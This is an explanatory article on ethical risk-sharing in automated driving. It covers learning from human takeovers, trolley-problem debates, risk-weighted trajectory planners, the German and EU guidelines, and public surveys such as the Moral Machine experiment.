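# Ethical choices in automated driving and whether they can be learned from human takeovers

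## What happens when a human takes over, and what the car records

In an automated car, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Private buyers can get such software as driver assistance, and in some cities taxis run with nobody at the wheel. Like a human driver, the software divides risk among people. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic, and a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian puts its occupants at risk of being hit from behind. Most of these choices are small ones about distance and speed on ordinary roads, but the best-known cases in the ethics of automated driving are dilemmas, in which every available action harms someone.

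Sometimes a human takes control because the car is choosing badly. This is called a takeover, and some cars automatically record what happens before and after it. Engineers have begun to train driving software on these records, hoping that the next version will not need the same correction. A car trained this way may well crash less, but it is harder to tell whether it has also learned an acceptable way to divide risk between its occupants and everyone else.

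### Levels of automation and the people who step in

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels by how the human and the system divide the driving. At Level 0 the human does all of it. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, while the human watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving, including watching the road. A Level 3 system works only in certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system is also limited in where it works, but it can bring the car to a low-risk stop without human help. A Level 5 system would manage this wherever a human could drive. The levels apply to whichever feature is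 switched on, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 0 on the way there. They also describe the role the designers intended, so a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 is still the driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, refers to a September 2026 revision that adds definitions of engagement and disengagement.

Better driving alone does not raise a system's automation level. Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro can follow a whole route through a city, but it is still a Level 2 system, and the driver must keep hands on the wheel and take over when necessary (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). Level 3 is still being tested in some places. *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (Vimal, 2026) reported in October that Volkswagen had received permission to test it on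 roads in Hefei, China. Waymo's driverless taxis were running in 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

The human who takes over may be a private driver, a safety driver or a remote operator. A private driver has no special training. At Level 2 they are supposed to watch the road all the time, while at Level 3 they may be reading a message when the request to take over comes.

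A safety driver is paid to sit in a test vehicle and intervene when needed. Manufacturers in California must test with a safety driver before they test without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out an exam for the job. Companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on Californian roads in the year to November 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) announced with its yearly disengagement reports. A disengagement is the moment when the automation switches off, and it need not involve danger. The DMV cited the overreporting of routine deactivations that had no bearing on safety when it explained why it was replacing these reports.

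A remote operator advises or directs a driverless car from a distance. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In one of its examples, a car stops because something in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed, but the system still does all the driving. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time and can overrule the system. Only remote driving is a takeover in the strict sense, although the assistant's decision about the bag was also a human judgement about risk.

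### One takeover, from hazard to return of control

A Level 2 car on a fast road might be 40 metres behind a slower lorry and closing the gap at 10 metres per second. The time-to-collision is how long the two would take to collide if both kept their present speed and course. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed, which here is four seconds. The software should be slowing the car by now, but it is not.

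The driver has to notice this. As a lorry gets closer, it takes up more of the view, an effect researchers call looming. Wang and Zhou (2026) measure looming in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* as closing speed divided by distance, the inverse of time-to-collision. Looming is probably not the driver's only cue. The driver may also feel that the car has not begun to brake, or may have distrusted it since the last bend.

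The driver then makes a first input, usually by braking or steering, and the automation disengages, often so quickly that the two seem to be one event. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou collected from ordinary road use, the driver's action began while the assistance was still on. The median lead was under a tenth of a second. The order depends partly on how each manufacturer has set up its system. Braking commonly switches off the speed control, pressing the accelerator may only override it for a while, and a driver can also cancel with a button without touching a pedal. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, describes drivers using gentler inputs to nudge the car through awkward spots. A researcher who searches only for disengagements will miss any correction that leaves the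 automation running.

Recovery takes longer than the switch, and during it the numbers can get worse even when the driver is doing well. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which time-to-collision changes as

−1 + (gap × relative deceleration) / (closing speed)²

where relative deceleration is how fast the car is losing speed compared with the lorry. In the example, time-to-collision begins to rise only when the driver brakes harder than 10² / 40, or 2.5 metres per second squared. Half of that would be just enough to avoid the collision, if the lorry holds its speed and the driver brakes at once. So a driver who brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared will stop closing with 15 metres to spare, and time-to-collision will nevertheless fall for a little over a second first. A low value just after a takeover is therefore weak evidence that the human reacted badly.

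Wang and Zhou count the conflict as over when, for at least a second, the car has stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or time-to-collision is back to its earlier level. The human then keeps driving by hand. At Level 2, the driver decides when to switch the automation back on, and the episode ends when control returns to the car.

A Level 3 system requests a takeover when it detects a fault or approaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. It issues an alert, then keeps driving for some seconds while the human gets ready. *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* (Araluce, Bergasa and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this sequence in a driving simulator. When the simulated car's time-to-collision with another vehicle fell to five seconds, the system gave a visual and an audible warning. The driver, who in some runs had been busy with something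 else, then had 4.5 seconds to look around and prepare before receiving control. If the driver never looked at the road, the car kept control and made an emergency stop.

Who started a takeover matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn values from it. When the car requests a takeover, its software has detected a limit, and the human who responds may have had no objection to the car's driving up to then. A driver who takes over unasked may object to what the car was doing, or may want to turn off the road, change lanes or stop at a red light that the system cannot handle. A Level 3 user may also respond to something obvious, such as a burst tyre, before any request arrives.

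### What a takeover log contains and what it leaves out

Each of Wang and Zhou's takeover logs runs from ten seconds before the automation disengages to ten seconds after. It contains video from a forward-facing camera and up to 100 readings a second of speed, acceleration, steering angle and torque, both pedals, and whether the automation was on. It also includes the acceleration and path curvature the system was commanding, its alerts, and its estimates of the lane lines and of the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead.

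*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses richer logs from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers 30 seconds before the intervention and 30 seconds after it. The driving model takes in seven camera views and laser measurements of the surroundings, and the logs also store its output. Ten times a second, the model produces 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, gives each a confidence score and picks the path with the highest score. The car follows only the beginning of that path before the model plans again. The logs therefore show where the car was about to go when the human took over.

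The estimates in a log can be wrong, and sometimes the error is visible in the log itself. Wang and Zhou found clips in which a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded signals or appeared in them late. They could not tell which component was at fault.

Other gaps are harder to fill. Wang and Zhou's records include no video of the driver, so they do not show whether the driver who braked had seen the lorry, a child on the verge or a warning light. Wang and Zhou say that the timing of an input does not identify the cause of every disengagement, and that their model of average human braking does not measure what a particular driver expected. The records also cannot establish what would have happened if the automation had stayed on, and it may have been about to brake.

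Better instruments would help with some of this. Araluce and colleagues pointed a camera at the driver's face, calculated where on the screens the driver was looking, and matched that point with the object shown there. They could then compare what the driver looked at with what a supervisor thought the driver should have looked at. The matching is far easier in a simulator than on a road, because the software already has a label for every pixel. Even so, the result is only a list of objects the driver looked at. It doesn't show why the driver acted, since a driver can look straight at a cyclist and swerve because of a lorry.

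Regulators want records for other purposes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* describes a proposed recorder for Level 3 to 5 vehicles that would store the exchanges between driver and system around a critical event. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the main aims are to monitor safety and establish when the system was in control, neither of which requires knowing why the human acted.

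### How a driving model learns from recorded driving

A driving model's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. The simplest way to get one is imitation learning. Engineers show the model situations recorded from many hours of good human driving and adjust it until its output comes close to what the human did. Nobody has to write down what good driving is, but the model is given only the situations and the actions, without the reasons for them.

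A model trained to imitate good drivers sees few examples of a car that has drifted to the edge of the lane, because good drivers stay near the middle. If the model steers slightly wrong and the car moves 20 centimetres to one side, the view ahead is a little unlike anything in the training data, so the next action is likely to be a little worse and the car drifts further. For a crude estimate of the effect, suppose a model acts ten times a second and makes a mistake once in a thousand actions. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in ten seconds of driving. If every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about five, or roughly fifty times as many. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

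Takeovers are attractive because they show how a human gets out of a situation the car has driven itself into, which ordinary recordings don't. Ren and colleagues place their work in the same line of research as DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the right action for situations the model has reached by itself, and a later variant that collects the corrections through human takeovers. They also warn against copying the human uncritically. Drivers sometimes intervene when the car's plan was reasonable, and a model that imitates them may give up a good manoeuvre. A model also learns to react late if it imitates drivers who intervene late.

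Preference learning works from judgements that one action is better than another, or that an action is acceptable or not. A takeover looks like such a judgement, since the human appears to have rejected what the car was doing, and it requires no extra data collection. Ren and colleagues count a takeover during a recorded six-second path against that path, but they don't assume that any particular unused plan would have been right. That caution is sensible. The log records that someone intervened, but inferring that the car was driving badly is a mistake whenever the driver only wanted to turn off onto another road.

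Engineers then have to test whether the new policy is better. They can replay a log, have the model produce a plan at each moment and measure how far the plan is from the path the human took. This takes little computing, but the model's plans don't affect what happens next. If the model steers towards the kerb, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, so the drift described above never starts. In a closed-loop test, the model's own actions determine what it meets next. Ren and colleagues rebuilt real takeover scenes as simulations, moved the simulated car according to the model's plan, and generated new camera images and laser readings from its new position. The loop was not completely closed, because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. They could not brake to let the car in or swerve off the road to avoid it, as real drivers might have.

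A run counted as a success in that test if it passed automated checks, among them that the model's output was valid and that the car hit no moving object, fixed obstacle or kerb. Engineers can use such a count to find out whether takeovers teach a car to avoid crashes, but not whether they teach it whom to expose to risk. For example, a car might be about to pass a cyclist on a narrow road with a lorry coming the other way. One driver takes over and steers towards the lorry, which gives the cyclist another half-metre but puts the people in the car at more risk. Another driver in the same position steers towards the cyclist. Neither car hits anything, so both pass a collision check. Two models, each trained on many drivers of one sort, could therefore have identical success rates but treat cyclists quite differently. Choosing between them requires a view about how much risk a car's occupants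 may put on someone outside it, which engineers cannot get from a collision count.

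## Philosophical arguments about what a car owes the people it puts at risk

A driver passing between a cyclist and a lorry can move closer to either one, and each choice divides the danger differently. Philosophers who ask which division is right have mostly started from much starker cases, in which somebody is certain to die. Much of the literature on automated cars is a debate about whether those cases are a sensible starting point.

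### The trolley problem on the road

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram whose driver can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may switch tracks, but not that a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, although the numbers are the same. Keeling (2019) sets out Foot's explanation in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. The tram driver will kill somebody either way, and the duty not to kill five people is stronger than the duty not to kill one. The surgeon can let five people die without killing anyone, and the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that the trolley problem is, strictly speaking, the puzzle of why killing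 one to save five seems permissible in some such cases and not in others. Most people who write about cars use the name for any dilemma roughly like these.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives a typical version of the trolley problem for cars. A child runs into the road just before a tunnel, too close for the car to stop. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its own occupant.

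In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, said that the company's cars would put their occupants first in such cases, because the occupant's death might be the only one the car could be sure of preventing. Nyholm recounts that after an outcry, von Hugo said his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had made no such decision. But a manufacturer cannot stay neutral by declining to decide. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, point out that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable crash, whether its engineers wrote a rule for it or the reaction follows from how the car generally drives.

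### Whether dilemmas help with real driving

Some critics doubt that a car will ever face such a choice. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher whose objections Keeling reports, argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma, while one going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to carry out a choice. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics that on a real road the best response to all these cases is a full emergency stop, because tyres have limited grip and turning leaves less of it for braking.

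Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also opposes swerving, but for a moral reason. Lawlor argues that even if a bystander ought to divert the tram, a car should swerve only when it can do so without putting other people at risk. Unlike Davnall's argument, this would still be a reason to brake when swerving would reduce the total harm.

Keeling thinks the dilemmas could be useful even if they never happen. Physicists use a law about ideal gases, whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law helps show how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. Dilemmas might similarly show which features of an action make it right or wrong. In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake and let the motorcyclist kill several pedestrians, or save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist,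 who will die. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If so, reducing harm cannot be the only thing that matters, and an engineer who programs a car only to reduce harm has made a mistake that could also affect ordinary driving. The comparison with physics is weak in one respect, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, while Keeling has to assume that a moral distinction carries over to real roads unless someone gives a good reason to think otherwise.

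A more serious objection concerns uncertainty. A car's software may estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear. Goodall asks whether that car should change lanes. Tram cases do not involve such probabilities. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, criticise the analogy partly for this reason, and hold that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds that a car makes a series of choices rather than a single isolated one. Roff expects cars to use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The software always has incomplete information about the road, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states, revises them with each observation,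 and selects the action with the best expected total of present and future rewards. It repeats this process continually, and the choices it made seconds earlier determine whether an emergency arises.

Keeling replies with the standard formula for choosing under uncertainty:

expected value of an action = sum, over all possible situations, of (probability of the situation × value of the outcome in it)

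When a pedestrian may or may not step out, the calculation adds up the values of both possible situations, each weighted by its probability. Sensors and prediction software supply the probabilities, but people still have to supply the values, and Keeling claims that dilemmas help with this. That seems right, but how a risk is shared may also matter even when nobody is hurt, and a case in which every outcome is certain cannot isolate that factor. A close pass that ends safely may still have been unfair to the cyclist, who carried nearly all of the danger for the sake of someone else's journey.

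Dilemmas also tend to leave out responsibility. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore whether the person who diverts the tram would go to prison. Nyholm and Smids object that nobody can set legal and moral responsibility aside in real traffic. Nyholm reports a related point from the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, that the people on the tracks are all equally innocent, whereas a person whose recklessness caused a road emergency might fairly bear more of the risk. Keeling thinks this shows only that dilemmas give an incomplete answer, because if killing is worse than letting die, it remains worse even when fault matters too.

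The objection most relevant to learned driving comes from engineering. Philosophers who work from dilemmas tend to produce explicit rules, which neural networks do not contain. Roff observes that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of training episodes to handle a dilemma, and that someone would have to specify the right answer before training. Keeling largely accepts this objection to algorithms that take in a dilemma and return a verdict, and such algorithms also assume that the car knows far more than it will. But a standard can be used to judge a car's actions even if the car does not use it to choose them. Even if a policy learned from takeovers contains no rule about cyclists, its engineers will still need some standard to decide whether it treats cyclists acceptably.

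Himmelreich's last objection is that people disagree about morality, so society needs a political compromise rather than a philosopher's answer. Keeling accepts that the public must be able to live with the result, but denies that public acceptance makes a policy right, since a majority could accept an immoral one. Nyholm recommends using the comparison with the trolley problem as one method among several, partly because listing where it fails helps identify what matters on the road. Those failures suggest focusing on the small risks of ordinary driving rather than on emergencies.

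### Choices about distance, speed and position

In *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, published in The Conversation, Himmelreich recalls expecting to discuss life-and-death dilemmas with engineers at Stanford, but the engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk.

A car's position in its lane can shift risk from some road users to others. Goodall discusses a patent for a car that, when driving in the middle lane of a motorway with a large lorry on its left and a small car on its right, moves away from the lorry and closer to the small car to keep overall danger low. One human driver with this habit would make little difference. But if a whole fleet does it for millions of miles, lorry drivers can expect slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who have not been asked whether they agree. Similarly, a car might leave a longer gap behind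 vehicles that do more damage in a collision, which tend to be heavy. More of its crashes would then involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer on average.

Passing parked cars quickly saves the occupants time but puts the risk on someone who may step out. Suppose a child appears 12 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops in about 9 metres. From 50 km/h, it is still travelling at about 40 km/h when it reaches the child. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 past a 100-metre row of parked cars adds about five seconds to every trip, even though no child steps out on nearly all of them.

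In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 experts on automated driving, most of them academics, with a case about overtaking a cyclist. A car is carrying a passenger who has to reach an important meeting on time. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road where solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane. That lane is empty for the moment, but there is no safe place to pass in sight. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law where strict compliance would defeat its purpose. In answer to a more general question, one of them said that a car that took no risks would never move.

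Such interviews are a good way to collect the considerations that matter, which Suryana and colleagues sorted into thirteen categories, from legal compliance to comfort. But interviews cannot settle how to weigh these considerations against each other. Even "safety first" leaves open whose safety comes first, the cyclist's or that of the occupants and any oncoming driver.

Engineers can make the weighing explicit by putting numbers on it. Goodall describes a Google patent in which a car has stopped behind a large lorry that hides the traffic lights. The car could move into the left lane to see better. The software calculates a penalty for each bad event that might follow by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so its penalty is 2. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000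 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. If the car plans to turn right at the lights, moving left is certain to interfere with the turn, which has a magnitude of 50 and therefore a penalty of 50. This is more than seven times the penalties for all the possible collisions combined. These magnitudes treat hitting one pedestrian as being as bad as interfering with 2,000 turns. Goodall stresses that they are only examples, but anyone who chooses the magnitudes has to make a comparison of this kind.

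### A planner that distributes risk

Adding up penalties ignores who bears them. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that takes this into account. At each time step it generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one places on each road user, discards unacceptable paths where it can, and selects the remaining path with the lowest penalty.

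Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do. For the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go, with a spread of uncertainty around the likeliest path. For the harm, the planner first works out how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

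where v_A and v_B are the two speeds and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed at which they approach each other, and the fraction gives the lighter party most of the change. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 94% of it and the car 6%.

An S-shaped curve then converts the change in speed, adjusted for the part of the vehicle hit, into a harm value between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, using American crash records and measuring harm as the chance of a serious injury. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage. A path's risk to each road user is the highest value of collision probability times harm along that path. The planner does not add these values over time, because the chances of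 hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. A path that exceeds it is allowed only if no better class of path is available, so a car will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. Among acceptable paths, the planner minimises the sum of three costs, for risk, discomfort and lost time. If no acceptable path exists, only the risk cost counts. That cost is

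risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

where each w is an adjustable weight and each J stands for an ethical principle:

- J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk of everyone in the scene. Minimising it has the same effect as minimising the total.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The name refers to the idea, associated with John Rawls, of giving priority to the worst-off.
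- J_R, the responsibility term, reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

Responsibility is at least 0 and always less than 1. A cyclist who rides through a red light would get a higher value, and drivers of motor vehicles always get a small one because their vehicles' mass creates danger on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues subtract this term with the same weight as the Bayes term so that the planner never gains by endangering a responsible person. This works only if the responsibility term is also divided by the number of road users, a step missing from the printed formula. Without that step, a cyclist with a responsibility of 0.6 in a scene with two people would have a negative weight, and the two terms together would reward the planner for putting the cyclist at risk.

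The principles can disagree, for example when a car can pass a cyclist by path A or path B. The risks in this example are far higher than anyone should accept for an ordinary pass, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Total risk | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Average risk | 0.0025 | 0.003 |
| Difference in risk | 0.003 | 0 |
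| Highest individual risk | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Minimising total risk favours A. Protecting the worst-off person, the one at highest risk, favours B, as does equality. If the planner gives the Bayes and equality terms a weight of 1 each and ignores the others, the weighted sum is 0.0025 + 0.003 = 0.0055 for A and 0.003 for B. The planner chooses B because its sum is lower. It would choose A only if the Bayes term had more than six times the weight of the equality term. If the cyclist had a responsibility of 0.5, the cyclist's risk would count half in the average, and more than four times the weight would be enough.

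The planner's maximin term may not separate the two paths, because it depends on the harm a collision would do and not on its probability. Suppose a collision on either path would do a harm of 0.5 to the cyclist and 0.1 to the occupant. The cyclist's risk then comes from a collision probability of 0.8% on A and 0.6% on B, but the greatest possible harm is 0.5 on both. The planner raises this harm to a power γ because it is much larger than any of the risks; 0.5 to the tenth power is only about 0.001. The maximum acceptable risk could rule out a path before the maximin term is applied. A limit of 0.0035 rules out A as long as B is available, and a limit of 0.002 rules out both if the car can safely stay behind the bicycle.

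Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some made dangerous by hand. They gave all its principles equal weight and compared it to a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that did not factor in risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both planners that factored in risk lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, making the risk to pedestrians and cyclists much lower and the car's only slightly higher. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the people in the car.

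This shows that the formula does what its designers intended, but they judged the planner by the same estimates it was minimising. The simulated accidents are a more independent check, and they gave weaker support. The total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They could not test the responsibility term because the other road users did not react to the car. They also leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public agreement, and in the example above the choice between A and B depends on the weights.

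The definition of risk is also open to dispute. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, a 1% chance of a harm of 1 counts as much as a certain harm of 0.01. Goodall argues that the value of a life should rise much faster than the probability of death. People who accept a price for preventing anonymous deaths on future roads do not use that price to decide whether to rescue trapped miners.

### Claims instead of totals

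*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out Ethical Valence Theory, in which each road user has a claim not to be harmed. The claim is stronger when the injury would be worse. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it to protect that person ahead of others. A rule called a moral profile combines claims and valences. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence as long as the danger to its own occupants is not severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its occupants as long as the danger to someone with a higher valence is not severe. The theory does not add claims together, so many small injuries cannot outweigh a grave one.

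Evans and colleagues work through a case in which a car must hit a young pedestrian, another car or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own occupants the lowest. A collision counts as severe if the change in speed is more than 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian, or 7.78 for people in a head-on crash. At 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, all three collisions are severe. The altruistic car therefore goes back to protecting its occupants and hits the pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the wall. At half that speed, hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, and the altruistic car hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

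In the altruistic setting, the car runs over a child at 54 km/h because the setting uses a threshold, so a slight increase in speed can change whom the car protects. When Geisslinger and colleagues' planner switches between two acceptable paths, their values in its cost function are nearly equal, although its maximum acceptable risk can also produce an abrupt change.

The two approaches differ most in ordinary driving. Evans and colleagues apply their theory only when every available action would harm the occupants, harm someone else or break a traffic rule. If two paths are both legal and the software predicts no collision on either, a conventional planner chooses between them. The theory therefore doesn't determine how much room to give a cyclist on a quiet road.

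### German and European guidelines

Governments have asked for ethical guidance too. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published twenty rules. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote the first two in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. Under these two rules, the main purpose of automated driving is safety for all road users, and a system should not be licensed unless it promises to reduce harm.

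Evans and colleagues quote another rule, which forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, though it said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. It added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

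The ranking in Evans and colleagues' worked case breaks the rule on personal features because it puts young people above old ones. They accept that the rule may leave room only for broad categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". Geisslinger and colleagues' planner follows the rule but loses some accuracy by doing so. Goodall cites evidence that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, but a planner that used this to protect older people better would be distinguishing by age. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, hitting the one with a helmet does less harm but penalises the more careful rider. The rule does not clearly prevent this, because a helmet is not a personal feature of the kind it lists.

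An expert group advising the European Commission published twenty recommendations in 2020. As Geisslinger and colleagues report, it treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and called for shared ethical principles for distributing that risk. It held that no single principle is enough, and that pedestrians and cyclists should have protection similar to that of other road users. The simulated planner moved toward that standard but did not meet it. Suryana and colleagues find the recommendations useful for crashes but think they give too little help with routine choices, such as what to do behind the cyclist.

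The German commission also said that manufacturers should design highly automated cars so that an abrupt emergency handover to the driver is practically never necessary. The rule does not specify a number of seconds, so it does not settle whether the 4.5 seconds that drivers had in Araluce and colleagues' simulator would be enough. But it makes manufacturers responsible for keeping the car out of situations in which a distracted person must suddenly decide whom to endanger. If they succeed, their logs will contain few requested takeovers that show how a human would have chosen.

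## Surveys and votes on what a car should do

Researchers can also ask people how they would choose. Since 2015, psychologists and computer scientists have described dilemmas to large numbers of people and recorded what each thought the car should do. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their planner to be set by public agreement, and a survey is the most direct way to look for it. Some researchers want to turn the answers into rules or training data for cars.

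### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 182 to 451 people each for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents. They discarded the answers of anyone who failed an easy question about the scene, typically about a tenth of the sample.

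In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but an average of 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian. In another survey, participants imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member. This made the sacrifice seem less moral, but its average rating stayed above the middle of the scale.

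Participants answered differently when asked what they would buy. On a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it always protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised casualties and would therefore kill them and their relative. Bonnefon and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people to divide 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as something to buy.

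Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if everyone does it. The buyer of a protective car gets all the extra protection, while other people on the road face the extra danger. If everyone buys such a car, pedestrians, who sometimes include the buyers, are in more danger than most buyers think is right.

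Governments often solve such problems by regulation, but participants on average did not support a law that would force cars to make the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. For example, if automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country and the rule would prevent five more a year, delaying the cars by one week would lead to about 19 additional deaths, nearly as many as the rule would prevent in four years.

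That argument relies on what people said they would buy in 2015, when none of them could buy such a car. The question also described exactly how the car would kill them, which real buyers are unlikely to be told. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the gap may not last. It may also matter less for driverless taxis, because a passenger who orders one does not choose its program.

### The Moral Machine

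*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected answers on a far larger scale. Its website opened in June 2016, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions on it. Each visitor saw pictures of a car whose brakes had failed and clicked on whether they preferred it to stay on course or swerve. One group died in each outcome, and no one was merely injured.

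The website's software built the groups from twenty characters, including a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session had 13 scenarios. One was completely random, and the other 12 were split evenly among six comparisons: humans and pets, more and fewer lives, young and old, women and men, fit and unfit, and high and low social status. In every scenario the software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues calculate that the six comparisons allow 1,421,927 combinations of characters. The other variations multiply this by 18 (2 × 3 × 3), giving about 26 million scenarios.

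Because the software varied these features at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one mattered separately from the rest. For age, the estimate is

effect of age = probability of sparing the young − probability of sparing the old

averaged over all the other features. The result was 0.49. Sparing one group meant killing the other, so this corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. People had a moderate preference for pedestrians who were crossing legally. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

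Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They grouped the countries by how similar their nine preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence, including France itself. Most of the differences between clusters were in how strong the preferences were. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

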